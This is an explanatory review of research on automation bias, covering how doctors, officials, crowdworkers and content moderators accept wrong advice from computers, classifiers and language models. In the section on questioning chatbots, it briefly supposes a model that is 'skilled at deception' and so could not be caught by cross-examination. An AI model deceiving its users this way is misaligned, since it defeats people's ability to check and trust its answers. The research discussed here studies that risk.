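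The experiment shows that a confident tone contributes to over-reliance, but it doesn't show how much fluency contributes, because all the answers were well written. A supporting explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, both on medical questions and on whether a post is hate speech. Rastogi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which explanations that supported the AI's decision tended to worsen over-reliance.

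### Does more time help?

Several of these explanations imply that people in a hurry will accept more errors, and employers can change how much time their staff have. The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. An extra 15 seconds made people somewhat more likely to reject the flipped predictions, but 20 minutes of research made Recchia and colleagues' participants more confident in wrong answers.

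In *Bias in the Loop*, workers' total time barely correlated with their accuracy. When the researchers controlled for other factors, slower workers were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones. Workers chose their own pace, so slowness could have reflected care or confusion. Shaw and Nave instead imposed time pressure, which lowered people's accuracy when they worked alone. A correct chatbot made up for some of this loss, but a wrong one lowered accuracy whether or not people were rushed.

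These results may be consistent if extra time mainly helps people who haven't yet looked at the evidence. Ten seconds is barely enough to read a student's record, so someone with 25 seconds may notice a problem that someone with ten never reaches. Once people have seen the evidence, extra time helps only if they use it to look for reasons the answer could be wrong.

Even then, she may simply become more suspicious of everything. Collins notes that in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, whatever made people less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its right ones.

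### Why knowing the error rate helps so little

Knowing the error rate doesn't help a moderator choose which labels to check, because the rate doesn't identify the wrong ones. Suppose ten of her next 100 labels are wrong and she has time to check 20 properly. If she picks 20 at random, she will find two errors on average. If the system could mark the 20 labels with the lowest confidence scores, and six of the errors were among them, she would find six without knowing any more about the error rate.

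Workers in *Bias in the Loop* seem to have had no cue that a figure needed more attention. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one. The workers who saw the flipped predictions should have expected about five mistakes in 36 predictions even if the model had been 85% accurate, but nothing on the screen showed them which predictions were wrong either.

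People can still use the error rate to decide how often to check. A moderator who knows it might read every fifth post in full instead of every fiftieth. But most of her checks will confirm that the system was right, and a run of correct outputs is one reason people stop checking.

Sometimes there is a sign that an output is wrong, but people have to look for it. The students in the flight simulator knew that the aid sometimes failed, which gave them a general reason to check the gauges, but its prompts looked the same whether they were right or wrong. A chatbot's wrong answers also look like its right ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models can't reliably signal uncertainty.

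People can sometimes draw out a cue that a model's answer is wrong by questioning it further. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's preferred answer was wrong, and 72 of them still got it right. The researchers read these 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In another 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together by asking in several ways, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would probably not work on a model that was wrong but consistent, or skilled at deception.

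## How strong the bias is among doctors, officials and other professionals

Professional pilots shut down a healthy engine in the simulator, so expertise doesn't remove the bias altogether. Most of the people in the experiments on why errors go unchecked, however, were students, freelancers or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums of money. A radiologist reading a scan should be harder to mislead, because she knows far more about her task than they did and her mistakes can harm a patient.

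### Errors with and without wrong advice

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on the problem from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Of the 13,821 papers the search found, 74 met the review's criteria. Most of these studies found that computer advice improved people's performance overall.

Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, gives the numbers behind the review's estimate of the harm from wrong advice. She pooled four healthcare studies that had a comparison group. In three, people read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses checked children's drug infusions for errors, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

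| Task and year of study | Wrong decisions with the computer | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ECGs, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Reading ECGs, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Reading ECGs, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Checking drug infusions, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

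Wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The share of wrong decisions rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%.

People would have made most of these errors anyway. If the group with the computer had gone wrong only as often as the group without it, they would still have made about 180 of their 231 errors. In the 1995 study, the cases were hard for people as well as for the computer, and 70% of the decisions were wrong without it. The 87% therefore doesn't show that people accepted almost anything the computer printed.

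Wrong advice may affect treatment more than these figures suggest. In the 2009 study, 17 of the 56 residents (doctors in specialist training) who saw a wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with five of the 49 who saw no interpretation.

Goddard also found four studies that reported negative consultations, in which someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the computer's output. These made up 6% to 11% of cases. None of the four controlled for answers people might have changed without help, so she left them out of the pooled estimate.

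Even a rate of 7% can mean a substantial loss. In one of the four studies, clinicians got 29% of their answers right before using the system and 50% afterwards, but in 7% of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They therefore lost about a quarter of the answers they had originally got right. The system was an online search tool that didn't recommend answers, so some of these clinicians may have been misled by their own reading of what they found.

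### Doctors who distrusted the advice and still took some of it

Goddard's own experiment is one of the few designed to study automation bias in practising doctors. She asked 26 general practitioners in the United Kingdom to prescribe for 20 fictional patients. For each patient, they chose a prescription, saw advice from a simulated computer system, and could then change the prescription. The advice was right for 14 patients and wrong for six.

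The doctors' accuracy rose from 50% to 58%. They changed 68 wrong prescriptions to right ones and 27 right prescriptions to wrong ones, and 15 of the 26 doctors made at least one change from right to wrong. But they would have scored 70% by always following the advice, so overall they relied on it too little.

The doctors did not seem to distinguish good advice from bad. Of the 95 changes that made a prescription better or worse, 28% made it worse, about the share expected if the doctors had followed right and wrong advice equally readily. Their prescriptions still improved overall because most of the advice was right.

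Most of the participants noticed that some of the system's advice was dubious, and none said they always followed it. But this general distrust wasn't enough for them to know which advice to reject. Four called the system unreliable, yet each of them changed two to four prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of the four changed one or two right answers to wrong ones.

Doctors who said they trusted the simulator changed more prescriptions, but Goddard asked about trust only after they had finished, so some may have trusted it more because they had found its advice useful. The sample was also small and far from random. In the main recruitment round, Goddard sent invitations to 3,005 people and only 119 opened them, so the doctors who took part may have been unusually interested in such systems.

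### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Rosbach and colleagues, who found negative consultations in 7% of aided estimates, used a working AI model in their pathology experiment rather than made-up advice. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of them had more than 15 years' experience. Pathologists routinely estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue. If they overestimate it, a laboratory may test tissue that contains too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

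The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' average error still fell when they used it, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown on each image.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common. There were 19 in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it. But the AI's weight in the experts' final estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when they were rushed.

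Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the bias more severe, because the average error in the negative consultations was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This evidence is weak because errors varied widely from case to case and each group had only 19 cases, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. The countdown may also be a poor imitation of the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from a backlog of unread slides.

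Unlike the general practitioners, the pathologists seemed able to tell good advice from bad. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.74. When it was further from the truth, they still moved towards it, but gave it a weight of only 0.30.

Some of this difference may have had nothing to do with the AI, since the experts never read the slides a second time without it. An expert whose first estimate was badly off might have come closer to the truth, and so to an accurate AI estimate, just by looking at the slide again.

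### Experience and the ability to reject wrong advice

More experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the participants into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Relying less on an AI does not necessarily mean being better at spotting its errors, and the researchers point out that experienced staff might also underuse accurate advice.

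*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, gives a better idea of the effect of experience because it tested radiologists at three levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists saw a suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms and gave their own on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

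| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists accepted about four in five of the right suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists also gave the wrong rating for about four in five of the images with wrong suggestions, so they may have accepted right and wrong suggestions at about the same rate. The very experienced radiologists rejected many more of the wrong suggestions than the others did. In this experiment, experience seems to have made people better at judging the advice, not just more reluctant to take it.

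Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these readings with readings done without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported, so we don't know how many the radiologists would have misread unaided. The images that came with wrong suggestions could also have been harder than the others.

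*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did make that comparison. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven when they saw the AI's false finding. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

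This is good evidence that false AI findings mislead beginners, since the same people were less suspicious of the same scans without the AI. It is weaker evidence that highly experienced readers aren't misled, because each group appears to have had only three readers. One or two unusually careful people could explain the most experienced group's result.

Goddard's review found that people new to a task were generally more prone to follow wrong advice, but in some research they also gained the most from using a system. A hospital that let only senior staff use an AI might therefore prevent many of the errors it causes but lose much of its benefit. Unlike experience with the task, experience with the system itself can increase the bias. In one study in the review, people who knew a system well monitored it less closely.

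### Missing a cancer and misjudging a known one

Wrong suggestions can also cause omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to indicate the cancer. The readers also looked at the images less often and for shorter periods in these cases. This fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people don't examine the contrary evidence properly, and supports the theory that automation draws attention away from the underlying information.

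Doctors can also interpret an image correctly and still follow the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied residents who read breast images alongside a language model's risk estimates, some of which were wrong. The residents classified each image and separately decided what should happen to the patient next.

The wrong estimates made the residents' decisions about patients significantly worse, but did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their classifications. In 19.4% of the cases that residents classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. Residents combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

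This looks like the strong form of the bias, because the residents had apparently understood the image. The study treats it as residents letting the AI decide. But they may instead have thought the AI's estimate mattered more for the decision than for the classification. If a resident thinks an image looks harmless but the AI reports a high risk of cancer, ordering another test could be a reasonable precaution. She would still be mistaken if the image gave her enough reason to reject the estimate.

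Doctors using general-purpose language models seem to have the same problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, including when the model was wrong. It isn't clear whether such models mislead doctors more than older systems do. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that they do, because their wording is so fluent and assured, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

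### Officials and selective adherence

Research on automation bias has focused mainly on aviation and healthcare because people in those fields have long relied heavily on automated tools, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring. Public officials now receive algorithmic advice too, for example about which benefit claims to investigate. They may follow it because they trust the algorithm or because it confirms what they already think of the person it concerns. Following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype is called selective adherence.

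Measuring only how often officials follow advice would miss selective adherence, which is following advice more often when it fits what they already believe about a group. Suppose an algorithm flags equal numbers of claimants from two groups, and an official investigates 80% of those flagged from the group she distrusts but 40% of those flagged from the other. She follows the algorithm 60% of the time overall, the same as an official who investigates 60% of the flagged claimants in each group. But she treats claimants unfairly, and she can do so even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups.

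Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They gave people a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs that it might be wrong. In all three experiments, including the last, which tested civil servants, people did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials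 may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or been more careful about the impression they gave.

The researchers found no algorithm appreciation, which is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's, and described this as a lack of automation bias. That finding doesn't rule out automation bias, because officials could still have given both advisers too much weight. Still, the experiments count against the idea that officials defer to a prediction simply because a machine produced it.

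### Laboratory tasks and real work

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies in which people used AI to interpret data or make decisions. The studies disagreed about whether experts show automation bias, even when the systems worked in a similar way, by suggesting one option for the user to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the tasks differed in ways that researchers often failed to describe. Many studies also gave participants no realistic context, or did not test the people who would use the system.

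Experts may resist wrong advice partly because the machine's errors look odd to them. Goddard's review describes a study that found no automation bias in the use of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The software's false alarms were mostly in places that people tended not to find suspicious, so the readers could dismiss them fairly easily. By this reasoning, an AI whose mistakes are more humanlike could be more dangerous even if it makes fewer mistakes.

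A laboratory task can make professionals look either better or worse than they are at work. Rosbach and colleagues did not give the pathologists the clinical background or other views of the tissue that might have helped them catch the AI's errors. They also point out that the participants may have been less diligent than they would be with a real patient. But the simulated systems in the mammography and prescribing experiments were wrong in nearly a third of the test cases. A doctor has much less reason to stay alert if a system at work is wrong only once in a hundred cases.

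Some evidence comes from patients' actual care. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes research on ECG machines that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The clinicians accepted these errors even though they were responsible for the patients, but they did so much less often than the radiologists who were given wrong mammography suggestions.

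Responsibility for a patient gives a doctor a strong reason to check the AI's recommendation, but responsibility can also make following the AI feel safer, as it did for the Canadian judges and lawyers who wanted risk scores. Real-world incentives may therefore strengthen or weaken the bias, depending on which mistakes professionals are punished for.

### Percentages that measure different things

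The figures from these studies range from 5% to about 80%, but it would be a mistake to average them or to conclude that some professions are many times more biased than others. They are percentages of different things:

| Result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|
| Pathologists, 7% | Aided estimates in which an expert changed from right to wrong, out of all aided estimates |
| Four healthcare studies, 26% | Relative increase in the risk of a wrong decision, compared with people without the computer's wrong output |
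| Clinicians using ECG machines, about 25% | Wrong diagnoses that the clinicians accepted |
| Inexperienced radiologists, about 80% | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong, including any they would have given unaided |

The error rate can differ several times over depending on the denominator. The general practitioners in Goddard's study changed 27 right prescriptions to wrong ones. That is 5% of all 520 decisions, but 17% of the 156 decisions with wrong advice. The doctors could make this mistake only when their first answer was right, which it was about half the time. If that share was the same in the cases with wrong advice, the doctors gave up about a third of the right answers that the advice contradicted.

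## Flagging hate speech: what reviewers do when the AI is wrong

The moderator who took down the post quoting a slur saw it because a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, had flagged it. This one scores each post on how likely it is to be hateful. Platforms use such scores to choose which posts people review, so the AI affects the moderator's work before she reads anything.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms usually moderate posts. The platform's system checks posts and immediately removes those it flags with high confidence. Trained reviewers judge the less certain cases, along with posts that users report and appeals against the platform's decisions. If the system doesn't flag a post and nobody reports it, it stays up without review.

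According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), a site can show its reviewers a classifier's scores, send them only the posts close to the cut-off, or remove everything above the cut-off with no human involved. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes the widely used classifier Perspective API, advises against full automation because such models make mistakes.

When the classifier wrongly flags a post, the reviewer may make a commission error by accepting the flag. When it misses a hateful post, the result is an omission, but the reviewer is not to blame because, unlike the pilot with an altimeter in front of him, she has no way to notice a post that never reaches her queue. In that case, the company is relying on the classifier, not the reviewer.

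### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users write 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.5% are hateful. The classifier detects 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Not hateful | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 98.9% of all posts correctly, but only 29% of the posts it flags are hateful. A moderator who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily think a flagged post has a 99% chance of being hateful. This is the same mistake as trusting a positive cancer screening result too much.

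When an AI produces many wrong flags, even a moderate tendency to accept them leads reviewers to remove many harmless posts. Suppose the AI correctly flags 4,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 9,950 harmless ones. If reviewers accept every correct flag and 40% of the wrong ones, they remove 4,000 hateful posts and 3,980 harmless ones. If they accept only 10% of the wrong flags, they remove 995 harmless posts.

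Overriding the AI is also much easier to justify here than with the adviser that was right nine times in ten. A reviewer who accepted every flag would be right 29% of the time, while one who tossed a coin over each flag would be right half the time. But tossing a coin would leave half of the detected hate speech online, so the number of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's work.

The 1,000 missed posts are among the 986,050 that the classifier did not flag, or about one in every 986. The Snapchat moderators whom Calabrese and colleagues studied took about 18 seconds per post. At that speed, reviewers would need 70 hours to check all the flagged posts and almost 5,000 hours to check the rest. Someone checking unflagged posts at random would need about five hours to find one hateful post.

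The company could lower the score needed for a flag, which would catch more hate speech but also flag more harmless posts. Raising it would do the reverse.

### Which posts classifiers get wrong

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows how four of them performed on two sets of posts, each half hateful and half harmless. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with open hate. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or openly abusive language.

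| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The fifth service was OpenAI's, whose published error rates on ToxiGen don't match its published accuracy.

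Perspective rarely flagged a harmless post, but it missed three quarters of the implicit hate. Google's service missed very little open hate because it flagged so many posts of every kind. On 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong.

These rates would produce far more wrong flags on a real platform, where hateful posts are rare. With Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments, the million posts above would yield 3,955 correct flags and 32,835 wrong ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because most ordinary posts are about everyday topics such as lunch or football and are easier to classify than the harmless posts in a hate speech dataset.

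Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black". The services wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, as well as counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful speech. The researchers also cite earlier work in which classifiers associated features of African-American English with hate. If reviewers accept such flags, people who write in that dialect or argue against racism will lose more harmless posts than other users.

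The streaming site Twitch has similar problems with AutoMod, a tool that holds back chat messages for a streamer's moderators. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it by sending messages in private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had got through, it caught all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, although Twitch's guidelines allow such messages.

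Another classifier might have treated the same messages differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems and found that the systems scored identical sentences very differently, especially sentences about certain groups. So a moderator who defers to the flag is partly deferring to her employer's choice of supplier. A company could have reviewers check posts on which two systems disagree, but it should be wary of treating agreement as confirmation, because two classifiers that both react to slurs can make the same mistake about a post that quotes one to condemn it.

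Reviewers may find it particularly hard to reject a wrong flag on a post that contains a slur, because the post does look suspicious. A moderator who glances at it sees the same word that probably triggered the flag. In Goddard's review, by contrast, the false alarms that readers of medical scans dismissed looked odd to them.

### How much hate reaches a reviewer

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) studied a full day of Twitter from September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets using the platform's own definition of hate speech. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, an even smaller share than in the invented example. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, while scams and adult content were much more likely to have disappeared.

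Users may have deleted some of the missing 20% themselves. For the tweets that stayed up, we can't tell from the data whether the system missed them or a reviewer saw them and left them alone. The low removal rate is therefore poor evidence about automation bias, though it suggests that omissions were a much bigger problem than most experiments on reviewers would lead us to expect.

The researchers also ran classifiers on the tweets. No cut-off score caught most of the hate without also flagging many harmless tweets. The language model GPT-5.1, which is much newer than the tweets, caught a large share of the hate, but most of what it flagged was not hateful. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but did not attack a protected group, and others quoted hate.

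The scores were still useful for ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, that group would contain 32,000, of which about 1,450 would be hateful, or one in 22. A platform can sensibly ask reviewers to start with that group, but a high score is weak evidence that any particular tweet is hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a platform that used this ranking to guide its reviewers, and estimated users' exposure to hate from early likes, replies and shares. With the number of moderators Twitter later reported, review would have prevented only about a quarter of that exposure. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

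This estimate allows for three moderators to judge each tweet separately, at 100 tweets an hour each. But it seems to assume that moderators remove every hateful tweet they see, so it leaves out their mistakes. Using three moderators protects against one person's lapse, but less so if all three know that the system has ranked the tweet as probable hate.

### When the AI argues for a verdict

An explanation attached to a flag might help a reviewer notice that the system has misread a post, but it might also persuade her to accept the mistake. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, with 2,400 online workers in the United States and 100 tweets. They had GPT-3, a now very dated language model, write explanations of why each tweet was hateful and why it was not. The original labellers had disagreed with each other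 on half of the tweets.

Some respondents saw only a tweet. Others also saw an explanation arguing for one verdict, explanations for both verdicts side by side, or some background. All of them rated the tweet from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). Three people rated each tweet in each version, so each respondent apparently judged just one.

One Twitter user told readers to ban the Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated this tweet 2, 2 and 4. Three who read GPT-3's short argument that the tweet was hateful because it played down Nazi ideology rated it 4, 1 and 4. Three who read the opposite argument rated it 2, 1 and 1.

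The average ratings moved the same way. For tweets originally labeled "not hateful", the average was 3.16 without an explanation, 3.64 after a short argument that the tweet was hateful, and 2.73 after a short argument that it was not. For tweets labeled "hateful", a short argument that they were not lowered the average from 3.96 to 3.57. These shifts were statistically significant, so the arguments influenced people.

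Wang and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They compared the majority verdict of three people who had read an explanation with that of three others who had not, and counted any difference as a misclassification.

Two groups of three people can easily reach different majority verdicts even when neither group sees an explanation. If 60% of people consider a tweet hateful, two randomly chosen groups of three will disagree about 46% of the time, compared with about 5% if 90% of people consider it hateful. Some of the 20% is therefore probably ordinary disagreement, and the shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations misled people.

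Average ratings hardly changed when people saw arguments for both verdicts, but people who read short arguments for both sides still misclassified a significant number of tweets. An average can hide these errors because ratings may rise for some tweets and fall for others.

Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides led to fewer misclassifications. The arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. When the researchers excluded those 69, the number of misclassifications fell further. People who read to the end may be more careful anyway, so reading the whole text may not fully explain the further drop.

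The experiment shows that a one-sided case can sway people. But it didn't compare GPT-3's arguments with the same arguments from a person, so it can't show that people gave the case extra weight because it came from a machine.

### Professional moderators with wrong explanations

Calabrese and colleagues ran their experiment with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with structured explanations, which marked phrases in the post with short tags such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison".

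Some explanations were deliberately wrong. In each setting, 80% of the posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation. Another 10% broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and the last 10% broke no rule but were explained as violations. In one harmless post, the writer quoted an insult to women and then told the speaker to shut up. The correct tags marked "shut up" as disagreement, and the wrong version left out that tag. This is very close to the mistake that misled the moderator with the quoted slur.

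Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time. Showing them the text of the rule made no difference, probably because they already knew it. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts or posts with wrong explanations. In each setting, the moderators made a total of about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts, so a large rise in wrong removals would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have. The researchers took the answers they counted as correct from a public dataset, which they adapted to Snapchat's policy, and the moderators' judgements may sometimes have fit the policy better than those answers.

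The moderators were clearly reading the posts. Some criticised the inaccurate explanations, and some said they still had to read the whole post for context. Sixty percent said they used the tags consistently, so they hadn't avoided the errors by ignoring the explanations altogether.

This is the best evidence that trained reviewers can work faster with AI help without accepting more of its mistakes. But the explanations were much better than a real system's would be. The researchers wrote that the best available model would have been wrong about half the time, so they used human-made explanations and added errors by hand.

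The mix of posts was also very different from a queue in which most flags are wrong. Nine posts in ten broke the rules, so someone who removed everything would have scored 90%. When given no explanation, moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The experiment compared ways of explaining a suspected violation, and no group saw the posts unflagged, so it doesn't show whether the flag itself makes moderators more likely to remove a harmless post.

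### Real and random hints

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell useful AI hints from meaningless ones. The researchers recruited 100 people through the crowdwork site Clickworker to judge about 63 posts each. Some posts had highlights on phrases that a model had identified as expressing an intent, such as a threat, or as naming a group. Others had a classifier's confidence score. For comparison, some had random highlights or random scores.

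| What people saw | Accuracy | Average time per post |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 67% | 27 seconds |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 33 seconds |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 38 seconds |
| Group highlights | 68% | 34 seconds |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 40 seconds |
| Confidence score | 71% | 32 seconds |
| Random confidence score | 67% | 34 seconds |

Highlighting intent greatly improved the crowdworkers' accuracy, to well above the classifier's 70%. It also slowed them down, whereas similar tags made Snapchat's professional moderators faster. The moderators may have used the tags to find evidence for a rule they knew well, while the crowdworkers had more to work out.

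People could tell that random highlights were less useful, rating them 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.8 for the real intent highlights. They couldn't do the same with confidence scores, rating both real and random ones 3.1. Readers can judge a highlighted phrase for themselves, but a score of 0.9 gives them nothing to check.

People couldn't recognise random scores, but they were as accurate with random scores as with no score at all. They apparently gave the scores little weight. If they had followed random scores on half of the posts, and the scores were right half the time, their accuracy would have fallen to about 59%. The real scores may not have helped much either, because a difference of four percentage points could be chance in a study of this size.

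Carvallo and colleagues don't report separate results for posts the classifier got wrong, so intent highlights could have raised overall accuracy and still misled people on those posts. A random highlight is also easier to dismiss than a plausible mistake, so the random conditions are a mild test of over-reliance.

### Choosing the wrong law

Users can report some of the posts that a classifier misses, and AI can help them write the report. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people report illegal content. Under Article 16, a report should explain why the content is illegal, which is difficult for someone without legal training.

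*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI assistants for people flagging hate speech. The 450 participants, all members of the public living in Germany, looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law. A third had an assistant that recommended one law and gave a short reason. Another third had an "evaluative AI", which gave arguments for and against several options without recommending one. The rest had no AI.

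Each assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. On the post it got wrong, the recommending assistant highlighted the wrong law. The evaluative assistant didn't select a law, but it gave stronger arguments for the same wrong one.

| | Recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct law chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

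The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is large and statistically clear. The 4.7-point difference when it was right could be chance, but the researchers could not rule out a real disadvantage for the evaluative assistant. People also took longer with the evaluative assistant. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds with the recommendation.

The AI was wrong half the time in this experiment, which favours an assistant that limits the harm from errors. If both differences are real, people would be equally accurate with either assistant when the AI was right about 86% of the time. Above that, they would choose the correct law more often with a simple recommendation. An evaluative assistant might still be preferable if the remaining mistakes did serious harm.

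People's accuracy fell more when the AI suggested a wrong but closely related law, such as the incitement law for a post that broke the hate speech law, than when it suggested an irrelevant one. The evaluative assistant helped most with these plausible errors.

The researchers tested accuracy by comparing the two assistants with each other, so the results don't show how many of the people who followed a wrong recommendation would have chosen correctly on their own. Participants also had to classify posts that really were illegal, so their mistakes were about which law applied. A moderator who accepts a wrong flag makes a different mistake by removing a post that should have stayed up.

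Choosing the right law didn't lead people to choose milder actions. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of people with the evaluative assistant chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those with a recommendation, though this difference was not significant. Independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the two groups' written reasons.

### Why the results differ

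The experiments by Wang and by Sekwenz and their colleagues found that wrong AI output did substantial harm. Calabrese and colleagues detected none, and random hints did little harm in Carvallo's. The four differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Experiment | Participants | What decided the right answer | What the AI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Online workers | Ratings by people who saw no explanation | Paragraphs arguing for a verdict |
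| Calabrese and colleagues | Professional moderators | Dataset labels adapted to company policy | The text of a rule, or tagged phrases |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Online workers | Dataset labels for posts that senior moderators agreed on | Highlighted phrases, or a score |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Members of the public | German criminal law | One recommended law, or arguments about several |

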